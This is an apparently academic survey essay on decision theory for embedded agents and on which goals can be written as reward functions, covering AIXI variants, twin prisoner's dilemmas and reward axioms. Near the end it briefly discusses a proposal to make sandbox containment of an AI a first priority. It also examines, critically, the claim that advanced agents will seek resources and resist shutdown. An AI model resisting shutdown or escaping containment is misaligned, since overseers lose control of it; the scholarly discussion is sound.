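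Several fixes work only partly. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the \$10, because the genuine proof is short. But if a more complicated program pays out the same money, the spurious proof may be shorter. Adding uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go through the same reasoning on the assumption that it does. And if the agent thinks it would only ever turn right after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it may always turn left to avoid being a damaged agent.

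Random exploration does better, because an agent that sometimes takes a random action, at times it can't predict, collects real evidence about every action. But it learns what happens when it takes an action at random, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer won't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

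Demski and Garrabrant point out that humans find the choice easy, and that the difficulty is in specifying how an agent that knows about itself should make it. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will turn down \$10.

### An agent that its environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both, but a separate machine still runs the code. In the second, the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides.

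Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each step counts. The formula has only one maximum and contains no actions or observations. The programmers choose $\pi_1$, and the environment computes everything after that.

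Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting program may have to learn to avoid them. The agent can drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its environment may blur or disappear.

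This approach avoids the five-and-ten problem because it ranks starting programs by their results and doesn't say how an agent should reason about itself. But Demski and Garrabrant object that the ranking requires a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside. Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that we know far too little about $\rho$, which in our case is the universe.

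They also show that once the environment holds the agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent 1.

### Predicting actions along with observations

A less drastic change is to keep AIXI but have it predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ each assign probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to what the agent sees. After history $h$ and action $a$, it predicts the next percept $e$ by

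$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_i w_i(h,a)\, \nu_i(e \mid h, a), \qquad w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\, \nu_j(h,a)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight when the agent takes an action that was likely under that hypothesis, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world it is in.

Joint AIXI chooses its actions using a calculation more powerful than any of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses is the true process. Because it is hard to guarantee anything about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

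They use a very simple environment in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its percept. Adapting a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls to zero as the run gets longer. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses and keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

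Normalisation fixes part of this problem. The probabilities in the universal mixture can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation divides them by their total at each step so that they add up to 1. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks.

Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. If it wouldn't, it might learn well in practice.

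An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that radiation makes it misbehave, but it may also distrust itself without good reason. Wyeth describes an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island. After jumping in, it could swim or choose to sink. An agent that plans ahead in the usual way assumes it will swim. An agent that plans only its next action and predicts the rest may predict that it will sink, and so never jump in and find out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a proof that such an agent is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken.

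### Agents that predict one another

Prediction gets harder when the world contains other agents that are also predicting. If each agent simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and another AIXI is not computable, so when two AIXI agents share a world, neither agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

Adding the missing hypothesis can leave another one missing. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow, and works out the best response to that list. One player's best response may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. This can continue unless the lists are a fixed point, where each already contains the other player's best response. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs have a grain of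 truth if they give the other players' actual behaviour a probability above zero, which is the game-theory version of realisability.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, provide such a fixed point. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle, such as whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half.

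The oracle's answers can be consistent with the behavior they cause, even for a program that asks the oracle this question about itself and then does the opposite. The program outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, so a fixed answer would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, at random, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This is the borderline case, in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

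With a reflective oracle, agents of equal power can reason about each other as ordinary parts of the environment. In rock-paper-scissors, they can predict that both will play each move a third of the time, which is the standard equilibrium. Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs with access to the oracle, and it is itself such a program. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle increasingly well, but they call its need for unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

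*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction and mutual prediction. Each agent has beliefs about possible universes, each of which specifies the agent's own policy as well as its environment. After every step, the agent updates these beliefs on both its action and its percept. If it initially gives the true universe a probability above zero, its predictions converge to the truth, even though the other agents keep learning. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or their own similar device, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include agents that use the same predictor.

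An agent's beliefs about universes can link it to other agents. Two agents may run the same model or have found the same solution to the same problem. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will take the possibility of copies seriously.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

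An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose that whichever choice the agent makes, the other player makes the same one with probability $p$. Evidential decision theory takes the agent's choice as evidence about the other player's. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth

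$$1 \times p + 5 \times (1-p) = 5 - 4p.$$

Cooperation is better when $3p > 5 - 4p$, or $p > 5/7 \approx 0.71$.

| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges a choice only by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the other player, who cooperates with some fixed probability $q$. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is always higher. So the causal agent defects no matter how reliably the two players' choices match.

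The causal argument for defecting is that it gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, and the agent can't influence what the other player does. An action can also be evidence that something is true without making it true. Suppose that in a debugging agent's logs, sessions in which it asks a human for help usually end in failure, because it asks only when the fault is hard to find. Not asking wouldn't make the fault easier to find.

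A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that the agent already knows how hard the fault looks. Among equally hard faults, asking for help no longer predicts failure, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. By contrast, the link between the agent's decision and an exact copy's remains after the agent has taken everything into account, because whatever it knows about its own reasoning is equally true of the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning is correct for an agent that is outside the system it acts on. Inside that system, the agent's decision is one of the events to be predicted, and treating it as an outside intervention discards accurate information.

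Two copies of an evidential agent cooperate and get 3 each, while two copies of a causal agent defect and get 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that each cooperator would have got 5 by defecting alone. The disagreement is about whether that counterfactual is meaningful. If both copies are deterministic and receive the same input, they always make the same choice, so neither ever defects alone.

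Both sides agree that a programmer who writes the code for both players should make them cooperate, because the programmer causes both choices. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability $x$ that it is high. Alice loses $x^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high and costs her \$1, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. However, this approach requires her earlier self to foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

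#### When a copy's choice is evidence

The threshold of 5/7 is easy to misapply to agents that choose at random. If two copies each cooperate 95% of the time, with separate random draws, they match in 90.5% of rounds, which is above the threshold. But an agent that knows the 95% figure learns nothing about the other player from its own draw, since the other player cooperates 95% of the time either way. Evidential reasoning therefore also favours defection, which has an expected payoff of 4.80, compared with 2.85 for cooperation.

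The result changes if the agent is unsure what kind of agent it is. Suppose it thinks that it and its copy are equally likely to both cooperate 95% of the time or both cooperate 5% of the time. Its own choice is then evidence about which kind of pair they are, and the probability that its copy makes the same choice is 0.905 whichever way it chooses. The expected payoff is about 2.72 for cooperating and 1.38 for defecting. So the evidential case for cooperation depends on the agent's uncertainty about itself, which Meulemans and colleagues build into their agents.

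They show what happens over repeated rounds, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 and agents that care only about the present round. Two identical agents each start with some probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise assume that the other's policy is unrelated to their own. At these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose the initial probability of a copy is 10%, and an unrelated policy would defect in each early round with probability one half. Both agents defect for the first four rounds, as the probability of a copy rises to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. They cooperate from the fifth round on. If they initially give too little probability to a copy compared with a policy that always defects, they defect forever.

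Meulemans and colleagues call a set of policies an embedded equilibrium if no agent would do better by changing its policy, when the agents' similarities are taken into account. The definition of an ordinary Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same when one agent changes its own. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

Cooperation doesn't prove that an agent reasons this way. Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary agent, with separate beliefs about itself and its environment, can also cooperate if it mistakenly thinks the environment copies its action.

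#### Limits of the idealised theory

An agent can make accurate predictions and still behave badly, because it tests only its beliefs about the actions it takes. Suppose a debugging agent always repairs module A immediately, for an average return of −5, because it is convinced that running a test would reduce its return by 100. It never runs a test, so it never learns that a plan with tests has an average return of 5.29.

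In the general setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make each policy look best and that experience never contradicts. Embedded agents may be more prone to getting stuck with a bad policy in this way, since they can take merely deviating from it as evidence that they live in a bad universe. Forcing an agent to explore can get it unstuck, but random actions can also do permanent damage.

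The agents are also uncomputable, and any practical approximation will probably lack the grain of truth that the proofs require. The agents must all share the same oracle or predictor, so the theory assumes much of the coordination it is meant to explain. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure.

### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

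Most real agents learn from rewards instead of working out a decision theory. A value-based learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another one at random. This works if rewards depend only on the state and the action. If someone can predict or copy the agent, rewards may also depend on its policy.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is best given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, and that in some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some environments the learner normally can't converge to one, and then its policy never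 stops changing.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how a learner can miss the best policy. Suppose two copies train against each other and both currently cooperate 95% of the time, with separate random draws. Cooperating then earns each copy 2.85 on average and defecting earns 4.80, so both gradually learn to defect and end up with about 1 per round. Always cooperating would earn 3, but it isn't ratifiable. If the copies instead share their random numbers, so that they always match, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, and the same algorithm learns to cooperate. Whether the learner appears to follow causal or evidential decision theory therefore depends on whether the copies share random numbers during training.

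A learner may never settle on a policy. Suppose the fault-finding agent can't run tests, and an adversary with a copy of it puts the fault in B as often as the agent repairs A. If the agent repairs A 95% of the time, repairing A is worth −18.50 and repairing B is worth 8.50. The agent switches to B, the adversary moves the fault to A, and the agent switches back. The two repairs are worth the same only if the agent chooses each half of the time, which also gives its best possible return, −5. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value can't keep choosing each repair half of the time.

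### Copies and simulations of current software

Some of these problems can arise for any agent that is software someone can copy and run. A developer can watch a copy of the agent in a sandbox before deciding what permissions to give the original. The environment then responds to the agent's policy, as the interviewer does in the security guard example. Hardware faults and harness bugs can change an agent's actions, as radiation changes the robot's. Many agents now run on the same few models, so their choices may be linked even if they never communicate.

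An engineer can measure such a link by giving two copies the same decision many times and comparing how often the second cooperates when the first does and when it doesn't. If the two rates are equal, the first copy's choice carries no extra information about the second's. The overall rate of agreement is not enough, because two copies that each cooperate 95% of the time will often agree by chance. The test has to use the same random settings as the deployed system, because shared random numbers can create a link that separate ones don't.

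Other problems on the list arise for idealised reasoners. The spurious proof problem arises when an agent searches through proofs about its own source code and acts on what it finds, which language-model agents don't ordinarily do. The failure of joint AIXI requires a sequence of actions that no computer program could produce. Meulemans and colleagues point out that language models, like the agents they study, predict both their own actions and what the environment returns. But language models learn by gradient descent on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating, so the convergence proofs don't cover them.

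Copying can also mislead the people who run the agents. Suppose the debugging agent has seen two reports naming A, and an operator asks a second copy to check the decision. If the second copy sees the same two reports and follows the same rule, it will always agree, so its agreement leaves the chance that the repair is wrong at 1 in 17. To get a useful second opinion, the operator has to let the copy run its own tests.

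## Checking whether a goal can be written as a sum of rewards

The fault-finding agent's goal can be written as three rewards: −1 for a test, 10 for a correct repair and −20 for a wrong one. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed in this way, as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel and colleagues list this hypothesis as the third dogma of reinforcement learning.

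It combines three claims:

- Preferences fit expected utility. Each possible history has a number, its utility, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average utility.
- Utility adds up over time. The utility of a history is a sum of contributions from its steps, perhaps with a discount.
- Each contribution depends only on the latest experience, meaning the latest observation and action. A reward function with this property is a Markov reward.

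*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows which preferences satisfy all three. It defines a goal as a preference between gambles, which are probability distributions over finite histories. Each policy produces such a distribution at every step. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, they always prefer the first policy's distribution over the histories so far.

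### Four axioms for expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. A company that can't say whether a day's delay is better than, worse than or exactly as bad as a small leak of customer data violates this axiom.
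- Transitivity: someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: mixing the same alternative into two gambles doesn't change which is better. In Bowling and colleagues' example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
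- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. For the fault-finding agent, handing the problem over for a reward of 0 is exactly as good as a repair with a two-thirds chance of being right.

The utilities have no natural zero or unit, so utilities of 10, 0 and −20 for the three outcomes in the last example describe the same preferences as utilities of 1, 2/3 and 0.

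### From utility to reward

These four axioms are enough to define a reward if it may depend on the whole history. Let $u(h)$ be the utility of history $h$, and let $h \cdot t$ be that history followed by a new experience $t$. The reward for $t$ is the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

When we add these rewards up, everything cancels except the final utility minus the starting utility, so maximising the expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility.

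A reward function that depends on the whole history can be very large. With ten kinds of experience, there are ten billion histories of length ten, and each may need its own reward. Whoever computes the reward must also remember everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for a bounded agent or observer.

To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for "experience $t$, then gamble $A$". The axiom says that every experience $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles $A$ and $B$, the designer is indifferent between these two mixtures:

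$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of utility, this means that

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

So putting $t$ in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

In the fault-finding example, $\gamma(t)$ is 1 for a test. Suppose a coin flip decides between testing and then making a correct repair, with a return of 9, and making a wrong repair at once, with a return of −20. Moving the test to the other outcome changes the returns to 10 and −21. The average is −5.5 either way, so it doesn't matter which outcome includes the test.

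The Markov reward now takes one more line. Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0. Then

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

and $u(t)$ is the reward for $t$. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. With ten kinds of experience, the designer needs only twenty numbers, a reward and a discount for each.

The discount can differ between experiences, so the theorem covers more goals than the usual formula with one fixed $\gamma$. The earlier *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a slightly weaker condition, requiring only that the past never reverses a preference between two futures. It derives the same formula, but the multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1.

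The theorem settles the hypothesis only for goals that fit its assumptions. Suppose a designer wants a system that would refuse a harmful request, even if nobody ever makes one. If nobody does, two policies that differ only in their response to that request produce identical histories, so no reward based on histories can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption.

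### A task that no Markov reward captures

One definition of a task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) is a set of acceptable policies. A Markov reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible value and every other policy has a lower one. The paper's main example of a task that no Markov reward can express has only two states and two actions.

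Suppose a company has a debugging agent check a program every morning and evening, each time with tool 1 or tool 2. The company wants the agent to use different tools at the two times, so that a flaw in one tool can't hide a bug all day. The state is the time of day, which alternates whatever the agent does. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the policy of using tool $i$ in the morning and tool $j$ in the evening. The acceptable policies are $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$.

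Starting in the morning, with rewards $R$ and a discount factor below 1, the value of a policy is

$$V_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{R(\text{morning}, i)}{1-\gamma^2}}_{x_i} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma R(\text{evening}, j)}{1-\gamma^2}}_{y_j}.$$

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = x_1 + y_2 + x_2 + y_1 = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal, so no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

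The goal of using a different tool in the evening than in the morning violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference. The agent should use tool 2 in the evening if it used tool 1 in the morning, and tool 1 if it used tool 2, so its preference between the same two futures reverses depending on what it did earlier.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a test for tasks of this kind. A set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if one can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state. Here the list must include both tools in the morning and both in the evening, so it also permits using the same tool twice. The test also rules out tasks that require randomness, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

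For larger problems, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that first computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state and takes each action there. This makes the policy's value a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses a linear program to find rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. In polynomial time, it finds such rewards or shows that none exist. However, the list of acceptable policies can be very long, since 30 states with two actions each allow more than a billion deterministic policies.

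"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also tests the algorithm on random tasks, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks couldn't be expressed by any Markov reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer tasks were expressible. Random tasks aren't typical of what people want from machines, so these results don't show how often real goals have this problem.

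### Goals that break the other axioms

Incomparable values violate Completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether people can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. Someone who has no favourite may simply be indifferent. Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) shows how to tell the difference, using a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An indifferent person will prefer the egg once a dollar is added to it. Someone who still has no preference has a preferential gap.

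Transitivity can fail when small differences are impossible to notice. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller number each time. But this person can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three, so the preferences form a cycle.

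#### Limits on risk

Limits on the chance of failure break Independence. Suppose the company wants the highest expected return with at most a 5% chance of a wrong repair. Waiting for a lead of two results in a wrong repair 5.9% of the time, so the company prefers a lead of three, which cuts this to 1.5% but has a lower return. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent works on the fault or hands it over for a reward of 0. This halves the chance of a wrong repair, so both rules meet the limit. The company now prefers a lead of two, so mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed its preference.

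This kind of problem is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected sum subject to limits on others. The best policy may have to be random. Here the agent should wait for a lead of two with probability 0.80 and a lead of three otherwise. Its chance of a wrong repair is then exactly 5%, and its expected return is 5.17.

Penalties for variance break Independence too. Suppose an investor scores a gamble by its mean minus half its variance. A sure payment of 1 scores 1, and a coin flip between 0 and 4 scores 0, so the investor prefers the sure payment. But if the investor has only a half chance of getting the chosen option and otherwise receives 10, the sure payment scores −4.63 and the coin flip scores −3, so the investor prefers the coin flip.

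Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in a two-step problem. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, because the best choice depends on the past, and propose recording the first reward in the state. A Markov reward can then make that policy optimal, but the variance penalty still can't be written as an expected utility, because it violates Independence.

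Other forms of risk aversion satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose the fault-finding agent has utility $1 - e^{-0.1G}$, where $G$ is the return, so that losses count for more than equal gains. Waiting for a lead of three is then as good as a certain return of 2.14, while waiting for a lead of two is only as good as a certain return of −0.63. The agent therefore waits for a lead of three. Adding a test in front of any history $h$ changes its utility to

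$$u(\text{test} \cdot h) = (1 - e^{0.1}) + e^{0.1}\,u(h).$$

The multiplier is about 1.105, which is too large for Bowling and colleagues' theorem but is allowed by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version. The agent can still ignore how many tests it has already run.

#### Absolute priorities

Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no gain could justify any chance of it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) includes a "Safety First" axiom, under which any gamble with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. No gamble between a good outcome and the unsafe one is then exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome.

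In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not necessarily Continuity, still have a utility. It is a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if there is one unsafe outcome and preferences between safe gambles satisfy Continuity, two numbers are enough:

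$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\, u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe},\\ (-1,\, 0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe}.\end{cases}$$

The agent first minimises the probability of the unsafe outcome. If two options are equally safe, it compares them by their ordinary utility $u'$.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to MDPs where each experience has a vector of rewards and a matrix in place of the discount factor. If the diagonal entries of the matrices are below 1, a finite lexicographic MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. They explain that lexicographic MDPs violate only Continuity, while constrained MDPs also violate Independence.

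However, the paper's own safety model doesn't discount the chance of disaster, so it has a diagonal entry of exactly 1 and the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Discounting that entry would meet the condition, but a later disaster would then count for less than an earlier one.

A strict priority, like planning for the worst case, can make an agent useless. If the fault-finding agent puts avoiding wrong repairs above everything else, it never repairs anything. If a wrong repair instead carries a penalty of 200, the agent waits for a lead of four before repairing, and with a penalty of 20,000 it waits for a lead of seven. If its only options are testing and repairing, no finite penalty makes it test forever.

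Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, but suggest that keeping an AI system inside its sandbox could be a first priority. This would work best if the system can do useful work with no chance of escape, or at least if its useful options are all equally safe. Otherwise, the smallest difference in risk determines which option it chooses, regardless of how useful the options are.

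### Changing the state or the way rewards combine

The simplest fix is to add information to the state. In the example with two tools, the designer can replace "evening" with "evening after tool 1" and "evening after tool 2", and reward the agent for switching tools in the evening. Three states are then enough. In the worst case, the goal depends on every detail of the past, so the state has to include the whole history.

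A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and gives rewards based on its own state, so it keeps only the part of the past that matters for the reward. In temporal logic, a goal is a formula about the whole run, such as "always return to the charger". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that both can express some rankings of policies that no Markov reward can. But Markov rewards can also express some rankings that temporal logic can't. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can't rank three of them as good, better and best.

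Vector rewards are another option, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies for sets of acceptable policies. For one day of the two-tool task, the designer could count the uses of each tool and require both expected counts to be at least 1. This separates the acceptable deterministic policies from the other deterministic ones, but it also accepts an agent that flips a coin in the morning to choose one tool and uses it all day, because both of its expected counts are 1. Ranking the counts lexicographically doesn't help, because the good policies' values still add up to the same vector as the bad policies' values.

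*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards but changes how they are combined. Instead of the sum, a designer might need the maximum reward to score a drug search by its best compound, or the minimum to score a network by its slowest link. Many such summaries can be calculated one reward at a time. A mean, for example, requires only a running count and total. Tang and colleagues use these step-by-step calculations to derive versions of Bellman's equation for the maximum, the minimum, the variance and the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. They also build these versions into standard learning algorithms without changing the reward function or the state space.

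When outcomes are random, a fixed state space can still be a problem. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected value of its largest single reward, and has one choice left, between a sure 6 and a coin flip between 0 and 10. If it has earned nothing so far, it should take the 6, since the coin flip is worth only 5 on average. If it has already earned an 8, it should take the coin flip, which raises the expected maximum to 9, while the 6 adds nothing. The agent can't choose correctly in both cases unless its policy takes into account the largest reward so far.

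In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) propose a way to compare these options. They borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Rewards are the form of a goal, and the preferences over policies that they produce are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way.

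Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what they can express and how easy they are to work with. They list Markov rewards as easy to plan with but less expressive than most of the alternatives. They list temporal logic as more expressive, with a notion of time, and lexicographic rewards as more expressive but harder to plan with. The comparison is useful for seeing these tradeoffs, but it doesn't rank the languages.

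(Their informal summary of the 2021 theorem says that every finite environment has a task that Markov rewards can't express. The original only says that some environments do. An environment with a single state has no such task, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.)

This distinction also explains why only some extra rewards change a goal. Suppose the designer gives the fault-finding agent 1.5 points each time a report widens the lead. In a long run of tests, about 80% of reports widen it, so each test earns 0.2 points on average after its penalty of 1, and the agent never stops testing. The original goal is restored if the agent also loses 1.5 points each time the lead narrows and gives back its accumulated bonus when it makes a repair.

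All of this is about whether some reward expresses the goal. A designer can still choose a reward that expresses the wrong one.

### Must advanced agents maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that sufficiently advanced agents will become expected-utility maximisers whatever their designers intend. They reason that any other agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards, and that advanced agents won't do this. They often add that these agents will seek resources and resist shutdown. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

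The usual supporting argument is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's opening example is an academic who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges \$20 for each switch, and after three switches the academic has job A again and \$60 less.

An academic who knows what's coming can avoid this version by refusing one of the trades. But Gustafsson has a version that works against foresight. The academic holds A and knows that there will be up to three offers:

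1. Pay a little to keep A and end the trading. The academic still prefers A with this payment to B.
2. If the academic declines, swap A for B and end the trading.
3. If the academic declines again, swap A for C.

The academic would accept the last offer, because C is better than A. Declining the second offer therefore leads to C, and since B is better than C, the academic would accept the second offer. Declining the first offer therefore leads to B, so the academic pays to keep A. Refusing all three offers would have left the academic with A for free.

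Gustafsson gives similar arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity, he finds only an almost-money-pump. An agent that violates Continuity by having absolute priorities is therefore harder to criticise with a money-pump argument.

#### Is Completeness necessary?

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about strategies that no other strategy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

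He then considers the money pump for Completeness. An agent has the Fabergé egg and can swap it for the wedding album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has a preferential gap between the album and either version of the egg, so it might accept both trades and end up a dollar worse off.

But the agent can avoid this by following a policy Thornley suggests, which is never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy protects it from every money pump for Completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either.

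Gustafsson answers that only the options still available should matter to a rational choice. An agent that received the album as a gift could take the egg minus a dollar, so an agent that traded for the album should be free to do the same. This may be a good objection to the policy as an ideal of rationality, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI system won't follow the policy, as the argument about AI requires.

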